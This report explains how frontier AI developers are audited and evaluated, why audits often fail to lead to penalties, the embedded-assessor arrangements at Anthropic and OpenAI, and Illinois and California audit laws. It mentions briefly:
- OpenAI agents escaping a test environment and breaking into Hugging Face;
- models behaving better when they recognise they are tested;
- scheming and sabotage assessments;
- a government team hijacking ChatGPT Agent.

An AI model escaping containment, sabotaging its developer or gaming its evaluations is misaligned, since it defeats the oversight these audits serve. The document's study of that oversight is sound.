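# Who audits AI developers, and why audits of technology companies often fail to lead to enforcement

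## What an audit is, and the steps between an audit and a penalty

In an audit, an outside party compares a company's conduct or systems with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Audits are routine in finance, healthcare, food safety and public management, but fairly new in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish promises about how they will handle severe risks. Lawmakers and some of these companies increasingly turn to outside auditors to check whether the developers keep those promises.

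Private auditors cannot fine anyone. Only public authorities can, and many things can keep an audit's findings from leading to a fine. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed further audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultants and civil society groups. Only some of this work led to the results the auditors wanted, such as a product recall, a redesign or a new rule. But the survey included many researchers who had no contract with the company and no authority waiting for their report, so it is a poor guide to how often commissioned audits fail to produce results.

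### The parts of an audit

Larch, an invented frontier developer, has published a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Larch promises that its staff will test each new model before release to see whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that they will hold back any model whose score passes a set threshold until safeguards are working. A year later, someone wants to know whether Larch kept these promises.

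*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets out in detail what accountants need to answer such a question. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote it for examinations of anything other than past financial results. (Accountants call these examinations "assurance engagements" and usually keep the word "audit" for financial statements, but few people outside the profession make that distinction.) The standard lists five elements. The first is the involvement of three parties: the auditor; the auditee, which is Larch; and the people who rely on the result, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or Larch's customers. Larch may also use the report but cannot be its only user. The second is a subject that an auditor can identify and measure consistently, such as Larch's testing and release decisions over one year. The other three are suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written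 report, which the auditor signs.

Criteria are the rules, standards or company promises against which the auditor judges. IAASB expects them to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would reach similar results with them. Vague expectations do not qualify. An auditor can check whether Larch kept a promise of "no release before the safety committee has the biology results", but not whether "Larch takes biological risk seriously". Completeness is harder to achieve. If Larch's framework covers only public releases, an auditor could find perfect compliance without examining an unreleased model that Larch's engineers use every day, even if it is the company's riskiest.

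More evidence may not make up for poor quality. Under the IAASB's rules of thumb, which have exceptions, evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, what the auditor observes directly is more reliable than what staff report, and a record made at the time is more reliable than a later recollection. At Larch, the dated log of a release decision would be stronger evidence than the head of safety's account of it six months later.

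The work can be an attestation or a direct engagement. In an attestation, Larch first makes a claim, such as "we followed our framework throughout the year." The auditor then signs a conclusion, under set professional standards, on whether Larch has stated the claim fairly. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures Larch's conduct against the criteria without Larch measuring it first.

### Evaluations, certificates, internal audits and inspections

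Larch will undergo several other kinds of scrutiny that people often call audits. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An outside laboratory might set Larch's model several hundred problems in experimental biology and report the score. An auditor could use the score as evidence, but even an alarming score would not show whether Larch ran its own test on time or held the model back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for measuring organisations as well as models, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. It defines a frontier AI audit as doing both, using deep access to non-public information.

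A certification confirms that a company meets a general standard written for many companies. Larch's certificate for information security would show a customer that Larch has recognised procedures for protecting data, but it would not cover biology tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the end of 2025, developers generally held security certifications and commissioned outside evaluations of particular dangerous capabilities, but there was little evidence that anyone was checking whether they complied with their own safety frameworks.

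That paper is about internal audits, which a company carries out itself. Larch's internal auditors would report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine, and could see more of the company, more often, than most outsiders. But the public may never learn what they find. Birhane and colleagues use "internal" more broadly, for any auditor with a contract with the company, including the independent firms that online platforms must hire under European Union law. Most people would call those firms external.

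A regulator's inspection rests on legal power. Larch does not choose the inspectors or pay their fee, and the authority that sends them may be able to punish what they find. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the UK Information Commissioner's Office's fine on TikTok, for improper use of children's data, as an example of an AI audit that ended in a sanction. But the Information Commissioner's Office is a regulator that could impose a fine based on its own findings, without needing another body to act on them. The case is an encouraging sign that regulators' audits can lead to penalties, but it is weak evidence that private audits do.

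### How sure the auditor is, and what the auditor concludes

Assurance is the degree of confidence a reader can justifiably have in an auditor's conclusion. Professional standards define two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a direct opinion, such as that Larch followed its framework in all material respects. A departure is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and says only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that Larch materially departed from its framework.

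Reasonable and limited assurance differ in the work the auditor does. An auditor seeking reasonable assurance might trace a sample of Larch's releases from test to decision, check whether staff could have altered the logs, and rerun some of the tests. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview staff, read the policies and check whether the number of tests rose with the number of releases. A hurried reader can easily miss the difference between the two conclusions. Limited assurance also varies in strength. The IAASB requires that it be likely to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential, allows anything from there to just short of reasonable assurance, and does not ordinarily expect auditors to put a number on it. The auditor must therefore summarise the work behind the conclusion and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable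 assurance. A reader who skips that summary cannot tell how much assurance the conclusion provides. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier developers, with four "AI Assurance Levels".

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines even reasonable assurance as "high but not absolute". The regulation governs the annual audits that an EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires of very large online platforms and search engines. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period that the auditor examined. AI developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

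An auditor who finds nothing materially wrong gives an unmodified, or positive, conclusion. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on the kind of problem and how widespread it is.

| The trouble | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's claim is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse (negative) conclusion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer |

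Suppose Larch says that it tested all six of its releases on time, and the auditor finds one that it did not test on time. The auditor may write that the claim is fair "except for" that release, which is a qualified conclusion. If Larch skipped the test for most of the releases, the conclusion is adverse. If Larch refuses to hand over its release records, the auditor either resigns, where the law allows, or issues a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor reaches no conclusion. A disclaimer does not clear Larch, but it gives Larch a reason to withhold damaging records unless readers of the report treat a disclaimer as seriously as an adverse conclusion.

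Auditors use the same categories in other fields. *ISA 705 Revised* sets them out for financial statements, and the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes examples of all three modified conclusions for companies' sustainability reports.

For each obligation, DSA auditors conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means the auditor has found that the platform complied and is only suggesting improvements or remarking on the platform's own benchmarks, so it differs from a qualified conclusion, though the two can be confused. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion alone does not show whether the platform failed one obligation or a dozen. Auditors who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

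### From the conclusion to a penalty

Enforcement is action by a public authority that compels a company to change or penalises it for a breach. Suppose Larch broke its promise by releasing a model two weeks before the biology results came in. Seven things have to go right before an audit ends in a penalty that makes a difference.

1. The auditor is qualified and independent. One who cannot interpret Larch's test records may miss the breach, and one who hopes for next year's contract may describe it gently.
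2. The criteria capture the harm. If the framework promises only that Larch will "conduct testing", without a deadline, the early release breaches nothing.
3. The auditor gets enough access. The proof here is a comparison of two dates, and Larch holds the records of both.
4. The auditor states a clear conclusion. Advice that Larch "consider closer coordination between testing and release" would bury the finding.
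5. The report reaches an authority. Larch's board may read it, thank the auditor and file it.
6. The authority is able and willing to act. It needs legal power over this kind of breach, staff who can follow the report, and the stomach for a dispute with Larch's lawyers.
7. The penalty changes conduct. If two weeks' head start on a rival earned Larch more than the fine, Larch may do the same again.

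Failures early in this sequence are hard to see from outside because the audit still produces a report. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, cites research on New York City's hiring-algorithm law, under which audits could meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias. Some critics go further and describe an audit culture, in which producing checkable records replaces the conduct the records are meant to show.

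At the later steps, the problem is whether anyone has the power and the will to act on a finding. *No One to Blame* (2026), which offers a method for finding gaps in accountability for AI systems, draws on interviews suggesting that enforcing consequences is the critical bottleneck once a problem has been diagnosed. Practitioners' views are weaker evidence than a count of findings and fines, but the reasoning is sound, because the bodies that judge AI systems have powers ranging from formal sanctions to expressing disapproval. Even a regulator with strong powers need not follow the auditor. The European Commission, for example, receives the DSA audit reports and treats them as one source among several for supervision and enforcement.

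### Why weak steps compound

Imagine 1,000 companies that have all committed Larch's breach. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that every auditor is qualified and independent and that any penalty would change conduct. Five steps remain in doubt, and each succeeds four times in five. Adequate criteria catch the breach at 800 companies. At 640 of those the auditor also gets enough access, and 512 audits produce a clear conclusion. About 410 reports reach an authority, and the authority acts on about 328. As a formula:

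0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

No single step is likely to fail, yet a guilty company pays a penalty only about one time in three. If all seven steps are equally uncertain, the chance falls to 21%.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates. The method also calls for caution. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in the same way to explain why US federal programmes that need many approvals so rarely succeed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined their model and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case.

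The most important assumption is that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely. In practice they are correlated. A developer that picks a pliable auditor, for example, will probably also restrict access. If all the failures fall on the same companies, four in five companies get through every step and the chance of a penalty rises to 0.8. If each step instead fails for a different fifth of companies, every company fails at one step and no company is penalized. The same five success rates are therefore compatible with any chance of a penalty from 0 to 0.8. Three annual audits, each with an independent one-in-three chance of leading to a penalty, would catch a persistent offender about seven times in ten, but the audits are unlikely to be independent because a gap in the criteria will probably be the same every year.

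Even if all these objections are right, the chance of a penalty cannot exceed the chance of success at the weakest step. If the authority acts on one sound report in ten, better auditors and wider access cannot raise the chance of a penalty above one in ten.

The arithmetic concerns companies that broke a rule. For a company that complied, no penalty is the correct result, so a shortage of fines does not by itself prove that audits are failing. An audit can also do good without leading to a penalty. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. That was evaluation rather than auditing, but an audit could work the same way, and Larch might well repair a fault because somebody competent pointed it out. Brundage and colleagues also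 expect audits to help customers choose between developers, to help insurers price the risk, and to make developers prepare more carefully because they know an outsider is coming. Those benefits depend on the quality of the audit. A customer who buys from Larch because of a careless report is worse off than one who knew that nobody had checked. *Can AI be Accountable?* recounts a warning from Birhane and colleagues about companies that seek out such reports to look accountable, a practice known as audit-washing.

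## Who examines AI developers today

Most people who examine frontier developers carry out evaluations rather than audits. They test what a model can do, or whether it tends to deceive its users, and few check whether the company kept its promises. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

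### Nonprofit evaluators

The best-known examiner of AI developers is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. For most of its history, METR has measured what agents can do, from small code edits to AI research. This work is evaluation, and METR has resisted calling it auditing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude.

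Some of METR's newer work comes much closer to an audit. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models pose little danger of a particular kind, and METR reviews the argument using non-public material. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR examined a company's claim and published its verdict, much as an auditor would in an attestation. But it had no criteria fixed in advance for what counts as adequate support, so another reviewer could apply a different standard. It also had no power to make Anthropic revise anything.

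Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies the behaviour of AI systems and the quality of the tests that developers run on them. SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. This work is evaluation rather than auditing, because none of it checks a developer's conduct.

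Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make evaluation results meaningful outside the settings evaluators tested. Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Mallen nevertheless thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. An auditor could use such evidence with care.

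### Companies, government institutes and certifiers

Vals AI, a for-profit company, builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and focuses on the work of particular industries. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. The consulting firm Accenture works through Faculty, an AI business it bought in 2026. Faculty's planned work for Anthropic includes simulated attacks on safeguards and tests of whether models behave as intended. None of this work is an audit, because none of it compares a company's conduct with a rule.

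Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and found two security flaws. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computer systems that the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how typical such successes are, but few outsiders could have done the work at all. This testing is still evaluation, and a voluntary agreement does not give the government's testers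 an inspector's right of entry.

The clearest audits of AI developers are certifications of their security and management systems. These meet every part of the definition of an audit, because an outside firm assesses the developer against a published standard and records its conclusion in a certificate. But the firm uses general standards rather than the developer's own safety framework.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits that would cover those frameworks. AVERI launched in January 2026 and works on research and standards, but does not conduct audits itself. *Frontier AI Auditing*, with Brundage as lead author, argues that the public needs independent auditors who can study confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, because developers have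 good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders would need expertise to interpret them anyway.

### Small evaluators, very large companies

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR's $71 million is about a third of one per cent of $20 billion.

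METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Foundations and individuals provide most of its money, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, a stricter rule than it once had. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

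METR refuses fees from AI companies, which removes the most obvious source of pressure, but it still needs them to grant access to their models. It gets that access, and the computing power to run the models, for free, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they point to Anthropic's ties with the AI safety movement, from which METR itself came. Some of these connections may be unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a consultancy that assesses safety-critical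 systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

Accenture's position is weaker because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a developer should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

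### The promises of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other companies then disclosed similar‑period incidents. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the industry to slow down. As a first step, he proposed embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. He wrote that the assessors should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "employee-like access" too.

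President Trump presented a broader pledge at the White House on 29 September. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it came with a signal that the government would not regulate for now.

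Because that pledge says "or", a company can honour it by hiring an evaluator to test a safeguard, without anyone comparing the company's conduct with its safety framework. The accord also gives no instructions for carrying out the assessments, as RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* points out. Each signatory therefore had to negotiate its own terms with its own assessors.

In those negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's position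 had shifted by 8 October.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only within narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

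Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six team members as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. METR keeps the team's material from its other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners, and their agency can compel the bank to act.

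Only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. Anthropic says newer partners must first show they can keep secrets and do the work.

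A separate METR project shows how redaction can make a report's findings harder to check. Between August and October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded in November that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Yet Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could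 help other developers speed up.

The project shows that a company can leave an embarrassing conclusion untouched while removing most of the reasons for believing it, so that readers have to rely on METR's reputation. Anthropic will not necessarily redact as heavily again, because the project began before the embedded arrangement and ran under different terms.

### OpenAI's dismissals and its four agreements

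OpenAI took longer to settle its terms. In October, before it had announced any, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

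Both sides may be describing the same events, since OpenAI could regard giving information to an evaluator as mishandling it. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This is a dismissed employee's account of private conversations. But such fear would hamper assessors even if the dismissals were justified, because assessors depend on staff to tell them where to look.

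On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
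| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's assignment is the closest of these to an attestation because it starts from four stated claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. How strong the tests must be is a matter of judgement. Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. He also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second Transluce assessment, which both sides intend for early 2027, would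 come closer to doing this because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

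The rules on conversations are tighter still. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer therefore could not tell Apollo about a skipped test without the company's knowledge. The assessors also cannot read Slack, the messaging service staff use to discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen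 these relationships over time.

### What the developer still decides

Some jurisdictions are beginning to impose legal duties, but otherwise AI developers can choose whether to let anyone examine them, and sometimes whether to let the examination finish. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start running without permission. Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without any public disclosure. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. METR was more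 open about its position than most evaluators are, and it stood by its conclusions.

The developer also sets the timetable. SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release, but received four and cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are so rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

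A developer can influence a report without vetoing it. Outside researchers helped write the report on the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI changed its structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine. The researchers said the main findings remained. An auditor who signs a separate report would not normally let the company being audited choose its emphasis.

The developer decides what to do about the findings. Under the new terms, METR can tell the public that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate, and can complain if Anthropic redacts the reasons, but it cannot delay a release or require Anthropic to fix the safeguards.

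## What the law requires of AI audits

Illinois is the only US state that will require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in January 2028. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York law. California regulates who may work as an AI auditor but does not require any developer to hire one. The European Union requires developers to test their most powerful models, and a separate EU law requires yearly audits of very large online services, which now include ChatGPT.

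### The developers and promises that Illinois audits cover

The Illinois audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up that trained such a model before reaching that revenue would be exempt, however dangerous the model. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

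The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Larch's own promises therefore become criteria for the audit. Larch cannot leave out awkward subjects, because the framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of models that only Larch's staff use.

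But Larch still decides where to set its thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one. It could replace its promise to hold back a model with a promise to "consider further safeguards", and the auditor would then have to judge Larch against the weaker promise. The Act's only check on such a change is that Larch must publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

Section 10 also requires developers to publish a report with each new model and to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the compulsory audit does not cover them. An auditor could find Larch compliant in a year when Larch hid an incident from the state, unless hiding it also violated the framework.

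The framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day, and lawmakers set no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first audit reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Who may audit in Illinois

Larch picks its own auditor without the state's approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists, and so could a nonprofit evaluator that learned to audit.

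The work must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and document it, but not how to decide whether Larch's biology test was hard enough. The Act does not define the phrase or name any standard for AI safety, so two competent auditors could follow different procedures and both claim to comply.

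Illinois arguably requires audits by a profession that does not yet exist. Few companies meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, so a handful of capable auditing firms might be enough, and they have about 18 months to prepare between the law's signing and the start of the audit duty. The lack of standards is a bigger problem, because hiring today's evaluators would not produce an agreed way to audit a safety framework.

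Private auditors would need very little judgement for some of the work, such as comparing the date of a test with the date of a release. The Act also requires a developer to review whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model, and an auditor can confirm that the review took place without deciding whether it reached the right answer. Auditors need more judgement to decide whether a departure was material. Financial auditors make such decisions all the time, though with far more precedent to guide them. A developer might object that these judgements are subjective, but a company's judgement of its own safety is no less subjective, and the company has more to gain from a favourable answer. Scott Wisor, policy director at the Secure AI Project, told a reporter that without outside audits AI companies "grade their own homework", according to AnIntent.

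The Act bars an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other. Larch may pay its auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning Larch's shares or earning a bonus for a clean report. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether a consulting firm that sells Larch's products to its own clients could audit Larch. The Act also does not stop an auditor from examining controls that it helped Larch design, or require Larch to change auditors after a set number of years.

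### What the Illinois report must contain, and who sees it

The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Larch may require the auditor to read sensitive records on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act protects certain safety employees who take concerns to state or federal officials or to particular colleagues, but it does not protect them for going to the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about a skipped test would have to rely on other laws for protection.

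The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the methods and evidence, and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

Auditors can interpret "substantially complied" generously. If Larch tested five of its six releases on time, one auditor might find substantial compliance and another might not. The separate list of deviations is therefore more useful than the overall conclusion, because a material breach belongs on the list even when the conclusion is favourable. The Act does not specify whether auditors must provide reasonable or limited assurance, or what they should do when they cannot get enough evidence for a conclusion. Readers will therefore need to study the section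 on methods to judge how far they can rely on the audit.

The report goes to Larch. Within 30 days Larch must publish the report and a summary of its findings, and send a copy of the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Larch may first redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

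Officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report. They may ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the same redactions in that case. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit. But the audit clause gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report, and it does not require the auditor to alert them to a serious breach. If the auditor discovered that Larch had released a model before the biology results came in, the attorney general would first hear about it from Larch, after Larch's lawyers had decided what to redact.

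### The Illinois penalties

To penalize a company after a bad report, the attorney general must sue and prove a breach, such as going without an audit, making a prohibited false statement or failing to follow the framework. The National Law Review (2026) points out that this last ground exposes a company wherever its practice differs from its published commitments, as Larch's early release would. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so a customer who read the report could not.

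The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. If Larch has revenue of $20 billion a year, it takes in enough to cover the maximum fine for a first violation in about 26 minutes, and for a later one in about 79. Penalties could add up if a court treated every late test as a separate violation, but the Act has no rule for counting violations. Larch may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

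The Act penalizes only developers. An auditor who signed a careless report might face a claim, but only under another law. The emergency management agency can charge developers for the cost of administering the Act, which should help it pay for staff who can understand the reports.

Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the agency finds that it requires equivalent incident reporting and audits. The White House accord of September 2026 is unlikely to qualify because, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, its signatories agreed to audits voluntarily.

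### California regulates the auditors

California nearly required safety audits in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise that required transparency instead. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they do not have to hire anyone to check their compliance.

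On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who might audit AI developers. Under AB 1405, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who examined a Californian developer only for compliance with the Illinois Act would therefore probably not need to register.

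Registration mostly requires disclosure. According to Mondaq, auditors must list the California laws they audit against, any certifications they hold, the services they provide and the standards behind their procedures. These disclosures don't prove that an auditor could recognise a flawed biology test. The independence rules are stronger, and more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor must refuse work if a financial, business, employment or other interest would likely impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements.

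The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Illinois has no equivalent system.

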